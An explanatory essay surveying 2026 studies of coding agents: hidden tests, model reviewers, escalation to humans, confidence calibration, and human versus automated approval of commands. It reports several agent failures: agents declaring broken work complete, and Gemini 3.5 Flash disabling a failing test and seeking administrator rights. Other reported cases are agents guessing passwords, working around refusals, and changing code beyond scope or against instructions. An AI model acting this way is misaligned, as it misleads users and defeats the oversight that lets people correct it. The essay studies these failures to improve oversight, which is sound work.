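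The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but passing those tests was surprisingly weak evidence that the work was right. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. (Both figures are higher than 4.5% because they include requests that built on earlier failures.) Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agents testing what they wrote rather than what the request asked for.

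In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how it behaves. These three turned a function into a command. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make them work together on one function. The agent saw from the project's history that the decorators were brand new and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, and two of the three no longer worked when used alone. The visible tests for that part of the program passed, and the agent reported that its work was complete.

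In 38.5% of first failures, the work passed every test for the new request but broke earlier behaviour. This work would have passed a check on the new feature alone, so a test gate also needs to cover the features that earlier requests added.

The benchmark has some weaknesses. It uses only Python, and half of the projects started with fewer than about 430 lines of code. Some of the hidden tests are also unfair. A model re-examined the doubtful failures by running the code and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. If those cases are spread evenly, removing them would lower the failure rate from 4.5% to about 3.75% and raise the chance of 20 clean requests from 40% to about 47%, which still leaves most of the problem in place.

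### What one unnoticed mistake does

Chains might also fail because agents write code that is hard to build on. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave eleven models the same request on two versions of a project, one with the developers' code and the other with the agent's own code after it had passed the hidden tests. For every model, the two success rates were within four percentage points, and the rate on the agents' code was only one point lower on average. The comparison covers only the points in each project that the agent had reached correctly, with retries if necessary, so it may leave out some of the hardest work. Still, it suggests that who wrote the code matters much less than whether anyone has verified it.

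Five models then continued from work that had failed the hidden tests, as if nothing were wrong. They failed the next request 27% of the time on average, compared with 9% after verified work. These figures count only the next request's own tests, so the original mistake doesn't count twice.

Some of that gap arises because hard requests tend to come together. A model that fails one request is probably in a difficult part of the project, where it might have failed the next one anyway. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same next requests on the developers' code:

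| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The mistake itself therefore seems to add between 9 and 19 percentage points, although the result for Fable 5 is also consistent with no effect. Agents also rarely repaired old mistakes by accident. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

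This is a difficulty for people who would use consequences alone to judge which decisions need a person. If the agent builds ten more features on a wrong edit before anyone notices, restoring the old file may break all ten.

### One message after a failure

Cuadron and Gupta next gave the agents a little outside help. Whenever hidden tests failed after a request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%.

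The benefit varied widely between models. GLM-5.3 gained 22 percentage points and GPT-5.6 gained one, and for three of the ten models the gain could easily have been chance. The repairs also increased the share of attempts in which an agent broke a working feature, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent first had to rediscover what it had written.

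Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when it got the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. Naming the tests also led the agent to change more code, and it broke something else in 12.0% of these rounds, compared with 7.2% with the bare message.

The message could come from the shop's owner instead of a test suite. The owner could enter a discount code, see the wrong total and say so before asking for the next feature. The owner doesn't have to be right every time. In a related experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain.

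### Asking another model

A team without hidden tests might ask a second model whether the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of work. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write tests for it. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

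Seven of the reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, caught more mistakes but also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct work. These three accepted 68% to 82% of the wrong work they had produced themselves, compared with 37% to 52% of the rest.

In ordinary use, much less than half of the work is wrong, so most rejections would be mistakes. Suppose 86 of every 1,000 submissions are wrong, which is about the rate in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would catch about 20 of them and reject about 70 good submissions. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 50 and reject more than 500 good ones. With that many false alarms, the agent would lose most of the benefit of being told about its real mistakes.

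The test was hard because the model that wrote each piece of wrong work had already accepted it. The reviewers were also general-purpose models, and a model trained to review code, like the one OpenAI uses on its own pull requests, may do considerably better. The results are not evidence against automated approvers such as auto mode, whose task is different and probably easier.

### Would maintainers merge it?

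Both experiments used tests to decide what was correct. A project's maintainers may have other standards, since they have to keep working with the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' standards. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from Python projects, with tests to check whether a fix works.

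Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model gets 50%.

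After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some objections were to style or to code that didn't follow the project's conventions. More serious objections were that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

METR's results show that a good test score isn't the same as acceptable work, but METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a person usually gets comments and tries again. A team could also turn objections about conventions into written rules or automatic checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap between test scores and acceptable work could be quite different today.

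*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines what maintainers did with fixes meant to make software faster. They merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of people's. However, once a reviewer had approved a fix, the rates were almost the same, at 95% and 96%. The difference was mainly in fixes without an approval, where projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of people's. Maintainers may well trust familiar contributors more in those cases, so the overall gap isn't a pure measure of quality.

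The study also measured whether 30 of the merged fixes worked. Eighteen did, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a fix also passed on the old, slow code. GitLab's rule of starting with a failing test is meant to prevent this.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,387 agent pull requests that changed a program's code, and about half of them neither added nor altered a test. Projects merged 77% of the pull requests without test changes and 62% of those with them. Changes without tests may be smaller and safer, and existing tests may cover some of them. Even so, a merge is not strong evidence that anyone has shown the code to work. Maintainers reject some code that passes its tests and accept some that has hardly been tested, so test results and merge decisions can't substitute for each other.

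### The reply: better checks, hidden from the agent

People who would let checks decide can reasonably answer that these are failures of particular checks. The Microsoft tests ran on a demo that the agent had written. The Amazon agents relied on their own tests, and once hidden tests had verified their code, it was nearly as good to build on as the developers' code. On this view, the remedy is to write better checks and hide them from the agent. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running each hidden check costs about a tenth of a cent in computing, not counting the work of writing it.

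The case for hiding some of the checks is strong. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific documents. In the tasks that started from scratch, the builder received a written requirement and two example cases, while six more cases stayed hidden. Builders that finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A customer who looked only at the examples would have thought the job was almost done. Some drop was inevitable because Wang and colleagues chose hidden cases that covered what the examples left out, but the written requirement included those parts.

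Hidden checks are therefore good at exposing bad work, but it is less clear how much of it they can help fix. In the Amazon experiment, the agents failed to complete 49% of chains on average, and the bare message recovered 8 percentage points, or about a sixth of the failures. GLM-5.3 recovered about two fifths. Naming the failing tests should recover more, since it led to more repairs, but Cuadron and Gupta didn't report how many whole chains it would save.

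Hiding a check is also in tension with using it to help the agent. The Microsoft agents never saw the code of the 222 tests, only their names and results. That is roughly what the more helpful message contained, and it was enough for the agents to build a demo around the tests.

Hidden checks can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests cover so little that an incomplete fix passes, and others require details that the task never mentioned, so correct work fails. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro but has withdrawn that recommendation.

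*SWE-sweep* (2026) gives examples of tests that are too strict. One requires the exact wording of the original developer's error message. Another looks for a small helper function the developer wrote, and would fail an equally good fix that didn't include it. Developers often write a test to confirm their own change, and have no reason to think about other ways to make it. A team that hides such a test from an agent may block correct work for reasons the agent can't discover.

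### An experiment that would settle how much

None of these studies shows how far better checks would close the gap between passing tests and doing the job. Cuadron and Gupta used the same hidden tests to trigger the repairs and to score the result, so their gain may partly reflect agents fitting those tests. METR used maintainers, but its agents got no feedback. An experiment that combined the two could work as follows:

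1. Collect chains of real requests from projects whose maintainers are willing to review the results. Split the tests for each request at random into a feedback set and a scoring set. The agent gets no information about the scoring set.
2. Assign the chains at random to four groups. One group gets no outside check, and one can run the feedback tests freely. In the other two, the feedback tests stay hidden, and the agent learns either that something failed or which tests failed.
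3. Give every group the same number of attempts and the same budget, because an agent that simply tries more often might do better without any feedback.
4. Score the work with the unused tests. Disable parts of the requested code, as Ma and colleagues did, to confirm that the tests depend on it.
5. Have maintainers review the changes without knowing which group they came from, mixed with changes that people wrote.
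6. Record how long it took to write the checks and review the work.

If hidden checks brought the agents' work close to the human standard, measured by both the maintainers' judgment and the unused tests, there would be a strong case for letting an agent finish ordinary features alone. If scores rose on the feedback tests but barely rose on the other measures, the agents would mostly be learning to pass those tests. Ma and colleagues suggest further variations, such as limiting how often the agent can run the tests, reporting only how many failed, or giving a verdict only at the end.

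The experiment would need nearly 400 changes in each group to detect a rise in the merge rate from 50% to 60%, and more if changes in the same chain tend to succeed or fail together. By comparison, the maintainers in METR's study reviewed 296 AI-written patches in total.

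## Can an agent tell which cases to hand to a person?

A harness can stop an agent from running a database migration, but it can't stop the agent from guessing how a shop wants its discounts to work. The agent usually has to notice for itself that a person should make that kind of choice.

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask may misread what the user wanted.

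### Six reasons to stop

Six triggers for escalation are in use or under study.

| Trigger | What fires it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The task depends on something the agent can't find in the code, documents or history | The agent fills the gap with a plausible guess |
| Two rules in conflict | The agent can't follow both of two instructions, or an instruction contradicts the code | The agent follows one and doesn't mention the other |
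| Work growing beyond the request | The agent is about to change something the user didn't ask it to change | The request was vague, so the extra work looks like part of the task |
| Repeated denials | The harness or operating system refuses several actions | The agent finds a way around the refusal before the count reaches the limit |
| Stalled progress | The agent takes many steps without getting closer to the goal | Useless activity looks like work, or the limit stops a task that was about to recover |
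| Low stated confidence | The agent's estimate of its own success falls below a set figure | The agent is confident when it is wrong |

A program can count denials, as auto mode does, without relying on the agent's judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends the general rule of giving each kind of problem to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. A missing fact is much harder for a program to detect, because nothing happens when an agent overlooks one.

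Conflicting rules fall in between. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes an automatic search for contradictions in projects' instruction files. The search flagged 28 cases, and a manual check confirmed 16 of them. One file had a rule to put new components in one folder and, under the next heading, a rule to put them in a different one. An agent that follows either rule produces working code, so the contradiction can remain for a long time.

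A simple instruction seems to help when a document conflicts with the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends one sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code and list every inconsistency in its final reply. With that sentence, two agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The result doesn't cover conflicts the agents overlooked, and a report at the end is enough only if it was safe to follow the code in the meantime.

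Agents also keep to the limits of a task much better when somebody has stated them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none of the same scenarios with it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 128 requests. Before the requests stated their scope, Claude Code made changes outside the request in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. None of them did so once the scope was stated.

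A limit set in advance can be wrong, however, since the agent may discover that a correct fix needs a file outside the limit. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) lists three possible responses. The harness could forbid the change, the agent could request an extension from a person or another agent, or the agent could extend the limit itself and record why. Only requesting an extension can lead to a correct fix without letting the agent set its own limits.

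### What a confidence threshold demands

Many people's first idea is to have the agent ask whenever it is unsure. The expected-cost rule shows how sure it would have to be. For the change to shipping charges, asking costs $15 (*c*), the reviewer catches 80% of errors (*r*), and an error costs $1,500 (*L*). The agent should ask when *rpL* is greater than *c*, so:

*p* > 15 / (0.8 × 1,500) = 0.0125

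The agent should therefore ask whenever the chance of an error is above 1.25%. If the chance is 1%, a review prevents $12 of losses on average and isn't worth $15. If it is 5%, a review prevents $60. To apply this rule, the agent has to tell 99% sure from 95% sure. If it asked only when it was less than 70% sure, it could skip a $15 review that would have saved up to $360 on average.

Testing whether an agent can tell which cases to hand to a person takes a lot of data. Suppose an agent assigns 99% confidence to each of 100 decisions, but its real error rate is 5%. A person who checked all 100 would find five errors on average, but about 12% of the time they would find two or fewer, which is hard to distinguish from the one error expected at 99% confidence.

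*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents estimate their chances of success. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model then made its estimate, either from the task alone or after reading the finished patch. The copy could explore the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the patch | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after reading the patch |
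|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these estimates did little to separate successes from failures. Reading the patch seems to have made the estimates slightly worse, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

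After reading the patch, the models gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the attempts that failed. An agent that asked a person only when its estimate fell below 70% would have handed over none of those failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs before estimating, the share fell to 45%. In one case, a model gave an 85% chance to a one-line fix that was meant to make a field appear in a program's output. The version told to look for bugs found that a later step would still leave the field out, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

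A drop in confidence during the work was no more useful as a signal to ask for help. The average estimated chance of success for Claude's attempts fell from 58% when they were a quarter done to 17% when they were three-quarters done, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would often have interrupted work that was going well.

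These models are about a year old, and newer ones solve more of the tasks, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and success. A team can also correct overconfidence by recalibrating the estimates. If tasks with an estimate of 73% succeed 35% of the time, a program can replace 73 with 35. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), recalibration brought the stated probabilities much closer to the results, but the corrected figures predicted which programs would fail hardly better than the average pass rate did.

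Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes like the one to shipping charges, of which 900 have a 1% chance of error and 100 have a 5% chance. A perfectly recalibrated agent that can't tell the two groups apart would estimate the average, 1.4%, for every change. Because that is above the threshold for asking a person, it would ask about all 1,000.

| Policy | Questions | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
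| Never ask | 0 | $21,000 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | $19,200 |
| Ask only about the riskier 100 | 100 | $16,500 |

To decide which changes to hand to a person, an agent needs to rank them correctly by how likely they are to be wrong, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the stated confidence of the agents it tested was consistently too high, but concluded that the scores are still useful for ranking. A team could therefore have a person review the least certain tenth of an agent's work, if the team's records show that this tenth contains more than a tenth of the errors.

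### When a fact is missing

An agent doesn't need such fine distinctions when it is missing a fact, because it only has to notice that it is guessing. If three answers are equally plausible and only one is right, a guess is wrong two times in three, so asking is worthwhile unless the stakes are tiny.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested whether agents can tell when to ask a person. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. Some information was missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", and some was ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask questions of a simulated person, played by another model, which revealed a fact only when asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant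 question".

| Model | Queries: solved with all the facts | Queries: solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Software: solved with all the facts | Software: solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
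| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed. The agents did worse on software, possibly because they know so many common programming patterns that they can easily guess.

The scores for solved tasks make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because overlooking one fact was enough to fail a task. An agent that independently noticed each of four gaps 60% of the time would notice all four only 13% of the time. The simulated person was also less helpful than a good colleague, who would answer a vague question with "do you mean this?" But the table also shows the share of missing facts each model asked about, which doesn't depend on passing the task. In software, no model asked about more than 37% of them.

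When the agents failed, the GPT models mostly hadn't detected that anything was missing, but Claude often had. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

Most of the gaps in the database task only become visible once the work is under way, so asking everything at the start wouldn't have solved the problem. When Claude could read the task and ask questions but couldn't explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

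Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it for each relevant question and penalising it for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and solved more of the tasks it hadn't trained on. Training on database queries improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about database queries, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

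Newer models do much better when somebody tells them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it chose. It then wrote the software without further contact, and hidden tests checked the result. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%.

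For two of the weaker models, Li and colleagues compared this with two other conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions before building | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by the missing requirements. But even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents later described it wrongly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model.

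SWE-Clar's instructions require models to clarify the critical details and give them a separate phase to do so, so its results don't show that newer models know when to ask. HiL-Bench left the agent to decide when to ask. Teams should probably tell their agents to look for open questions before starting work, and expect more to come up later.

Comparing several agents' answers may not reveal a gap in the specification either. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity* describes six agents that built a rate limiter, a program that restricts how often each client can make requests. Each client has a balance of tokens that requests use up and that refills over time. The specification didn't define what should happen if a request needs more tokens than the balance can ever hold. Because the agents shared the same habits, five of the six wrote limiters that told the client to try again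 later, although the request could never succeed.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes that the agent actively search for cases to hand to a person. Before release, the agent constructs unusual cases in which two reasonable readings of the requirements give different results, and asks a person about them. After release, it watches for cases that earlier decisions don't cover. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should escalate its first refund of more than $1,000.

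### When the agent is stuck

Denials and stalled progress should be easier for an agent to recognize, because it can see the evidence directly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on that evidence. They introduced faults into the environments of 102 solvable repair tasks, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, they defined in advance what the agent had to see before it had enough evidence to stop. For the locked folder, this was a refused edit, followed by either a check of who owned the folder or a refused attempt to change its permissions.

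When only outside help could fix the fault, the eight models tested collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept retrying an edit, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it:

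| When only outside help could fix the fault | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that reached the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and weakening tests. Having an explicit way to ask for help, and permission to use it, apparently made many of the agents less persistent in trying to finish. Being able to stop doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because the agents could already end a run by reporting that they hadn't verified their work.

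The tool also made a few agents give up too early. Some faults cleared after two failed attempts, but in ten runs the agent escalated without a repair instead of trying again. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A limit on failed attempts therefore has to allow for temporary faults.

Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B submitted a request for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. Chen and colleagues added a program to the harness that watched for telling combinations of errors and reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible. The program didn't need the agent to estimate its confidence. On a separate set of tasks, the share of runs in which the agent properly asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then fixed the fault, as a person might have done, the share of completed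 repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

### Learning one developer's preferences

Developers also differ in how often they want an agent to ask. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built *Hedwig*, a coding agent that tries to learn this from what each developer approves, rejects and corrects. A small statistical model outside the language model calculates one score for each proposed action from 13 features, such as its size, its reach and earlier rejections of similar actions. Hedwig goes ahead with high-scoring actions, goes ahead with middling ones but lists them in a summary, and asks the developer about low-scoring ones. Fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, apply before the scoring.

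Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two simulated developers. The cautious one had rejected every change to public interfaces, data models or configuration. The permissive one had approved 19 of 20 changes. Hedwig learned from 20 invented decisions for each, repeated three times, and then did two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. Claude Code did the same tasks with the developer's preferences written in its instruction file. Another model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the operations and the permissive one about none.

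| Agent and developer | Times it asked | Necessary questions it asked | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code changed the signatures of two functions (the inputs they accept) without asking, although its instructions told it to ask first. Hedwig caught both changes, but it also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Some of these interruptions were deliberate, because Hedwig always keeps some oversight of changes to public interfaces.

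This is a demonstration more than a test, because each condition ran once, a difference of two questions could easily be chance, and no real developers took part. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible. I'm more worried about what it would learn from real people. It treats an approval as a sign of trust, but people who are tired of prompts approve things they haven't read, so it could learn to ask them fewer questions. It also uses the language model's stated confidence as a feature, and learning increased the weight on that feature for all three simulated developers in a further exercise.

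### Questions and interruptions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports these rates in its summary of the study as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

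Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent presumably should have asked in some of those cases, but the data can't show how many.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

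The agent asks more when tasks are harder, which is encouraging but doesn't mean it asks at the right moments. Anthropic notes that some questions may be unnecessary and that features such as plan mode may affect the rate. Another limitation is that a model classified the sessions. Since then, auto mode, which encourages the agent to keep working, has become the default in the terminal, so Claude Code may ask less often now.

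Complaints from users suggest that agents ask too little more often than too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from Microsoft, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories, including these:

| Failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
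| Running on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Doing work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints about agents asking too little outnumbered complaints about them asking too much by more than three to one. This ratio doesn't measure how often each problem happens, because people post about what annoys or alarms them, and they are more likely to post about a deleted file than a needless question.

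Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the failures. How often people had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, with an average severity of 1.9 out of 5. They considered acting without permission more serious and harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the pattern gives teams some reason to accept a few extra questions. Users see a needless question right away and can usually answer it in a minute, but they may not find out until much later that the agent should have asked one.

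### What to send the person

Even a well-timed question can waste a person's time if they have to read the whole session to answer it. UT Austin's slides recommend an exception report, which shows the person only what needs attention. In the example of the rate limiter, a person has approved three rules. The agent implements them, tests each one and searches for other code that depends on the limiter. Its report has four rows:

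| Check | Evidence | Result | Does a person need to look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject requests with an invalid cost | A named test | Pass | No |
| Never retry a request that is too large | A named test | Pass | No |
| Handle simultaneous requests in order | A named test | Pass | No |
| Other code that uses the limiter | One file assumes that every refused request can succeed later | Conflict | Yes: keep the old behaviour for that file, or change the file |

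The person has one question to answer and knows which file it concerns. They can safely ignore the three passing rows only if the tests are good, and agents often submit wrong work after passing tests they chose themselves. The slides therefore advise people to inspect the code as well when the risk justifies it.

Agents are better at describing what stopped them than what they have already done. Chen and colleagues had a model assess 3,149 of the requests for help from their experiment. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had saved and whether it had tested them. The model rated 74.1% of the requests as sufficient for someone to act on straight away. A form with a required field for progress would be an easy improvement.

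*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard format for such messages. The agent states why it is stopping, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. For smaller questions during a task, it offers a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. The default should be the option that is easiest to undo, because a busy person will sometimes miss the question.

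The message should also name the person who owns the decision. A question sent to a whole team may get no answer, or an answer from whoever sees it first. CHAP sends each escalation to the appropriate person or group, which works only if somebody has recorded who that is. In the shop, the owner decides how discounts work and a programmer decides how to organise the code. If an agent sent both questions to the programmer, it could easily get a confident answer about discounts from someone who shouldn't be deciding them.

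### Asking about two discount codes

Most of the triggers would not apply to decision (d), whether a customer may combine two codes. The work is part of the request, no rules conflict, nothing blocks the agent's edits, and the tests it writes will pass. The agent would probably be confident too, since any of the three versions works as written. Only the missing-fact trigger applies, and the agent may not notice that it has chosen a policy.

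The shop can improve the odds by telling the agent to list such choices before writing any code, and not to make them itself. One test order with two codes is enough to reveal the question, because each of the three versions charges a different total. If the owner is equally likely to want any of the three, a guess has a two-thirds chance of being wrong. The owner can't be mistaken about their own policy, so *r* is 1, and a $15 question is worthwhile if a wrong guess would cost more than $22.50, as a few dozen overgenerous discounts would.

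The agent's message could read:

> As the shop's owner, do you want to let customers use two discount codes on one order? On a $100 order with codes for 10% off and $20 off, the customer would pay $80 if only the better code applies. If both apply, they would pay $70 with the 10% taken off first, or $72 with the $20 taken off first. The old program has no discount codes, and I found no rule about this in the repository. Single codes work and pass their tests. Until you decide, the checkout will apply only the better code.

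The default is fairly safe because the shop can refund a customer who should have received both discounts, but can't easily ask for money back from one who received too much. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working on the error messages and the refunds.

Once the owner answers, the agent should record the decision in AGENTS.md and add a test for the $100 order, so that it doesn't have to ask again in a later session. If the shop then adds a free-delivery code, the agent should check whether the recorded rule covers it, and ask if it doesn't.

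## Do human approvers catch what automated checks miss?

Even when an agent stops at the right moment and asks a clear question, the escalation wastes time if the person approves the request without understanding it. Human review also adds little if the reviewer catches only what a classifier or test suite would have caught anyway.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the largest experiment on this question in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did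 no damage.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Fatigue probably explains much of that fall, although testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. But fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people less often might keep the share they catch closer to 17% than to 5%, but both rates are poor for a safeguard.

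Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either auto mode or a person could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so having a person also review every prompt would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

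People were also worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed, stopping 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The missed commands probably looked more harmless to people too. A team that already runs auto mode should therefore use about 5%, not 13.6%, as the reviewer's catch rate in the expected-cost rule. The 5% estimate is based on only 116 missed commands, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

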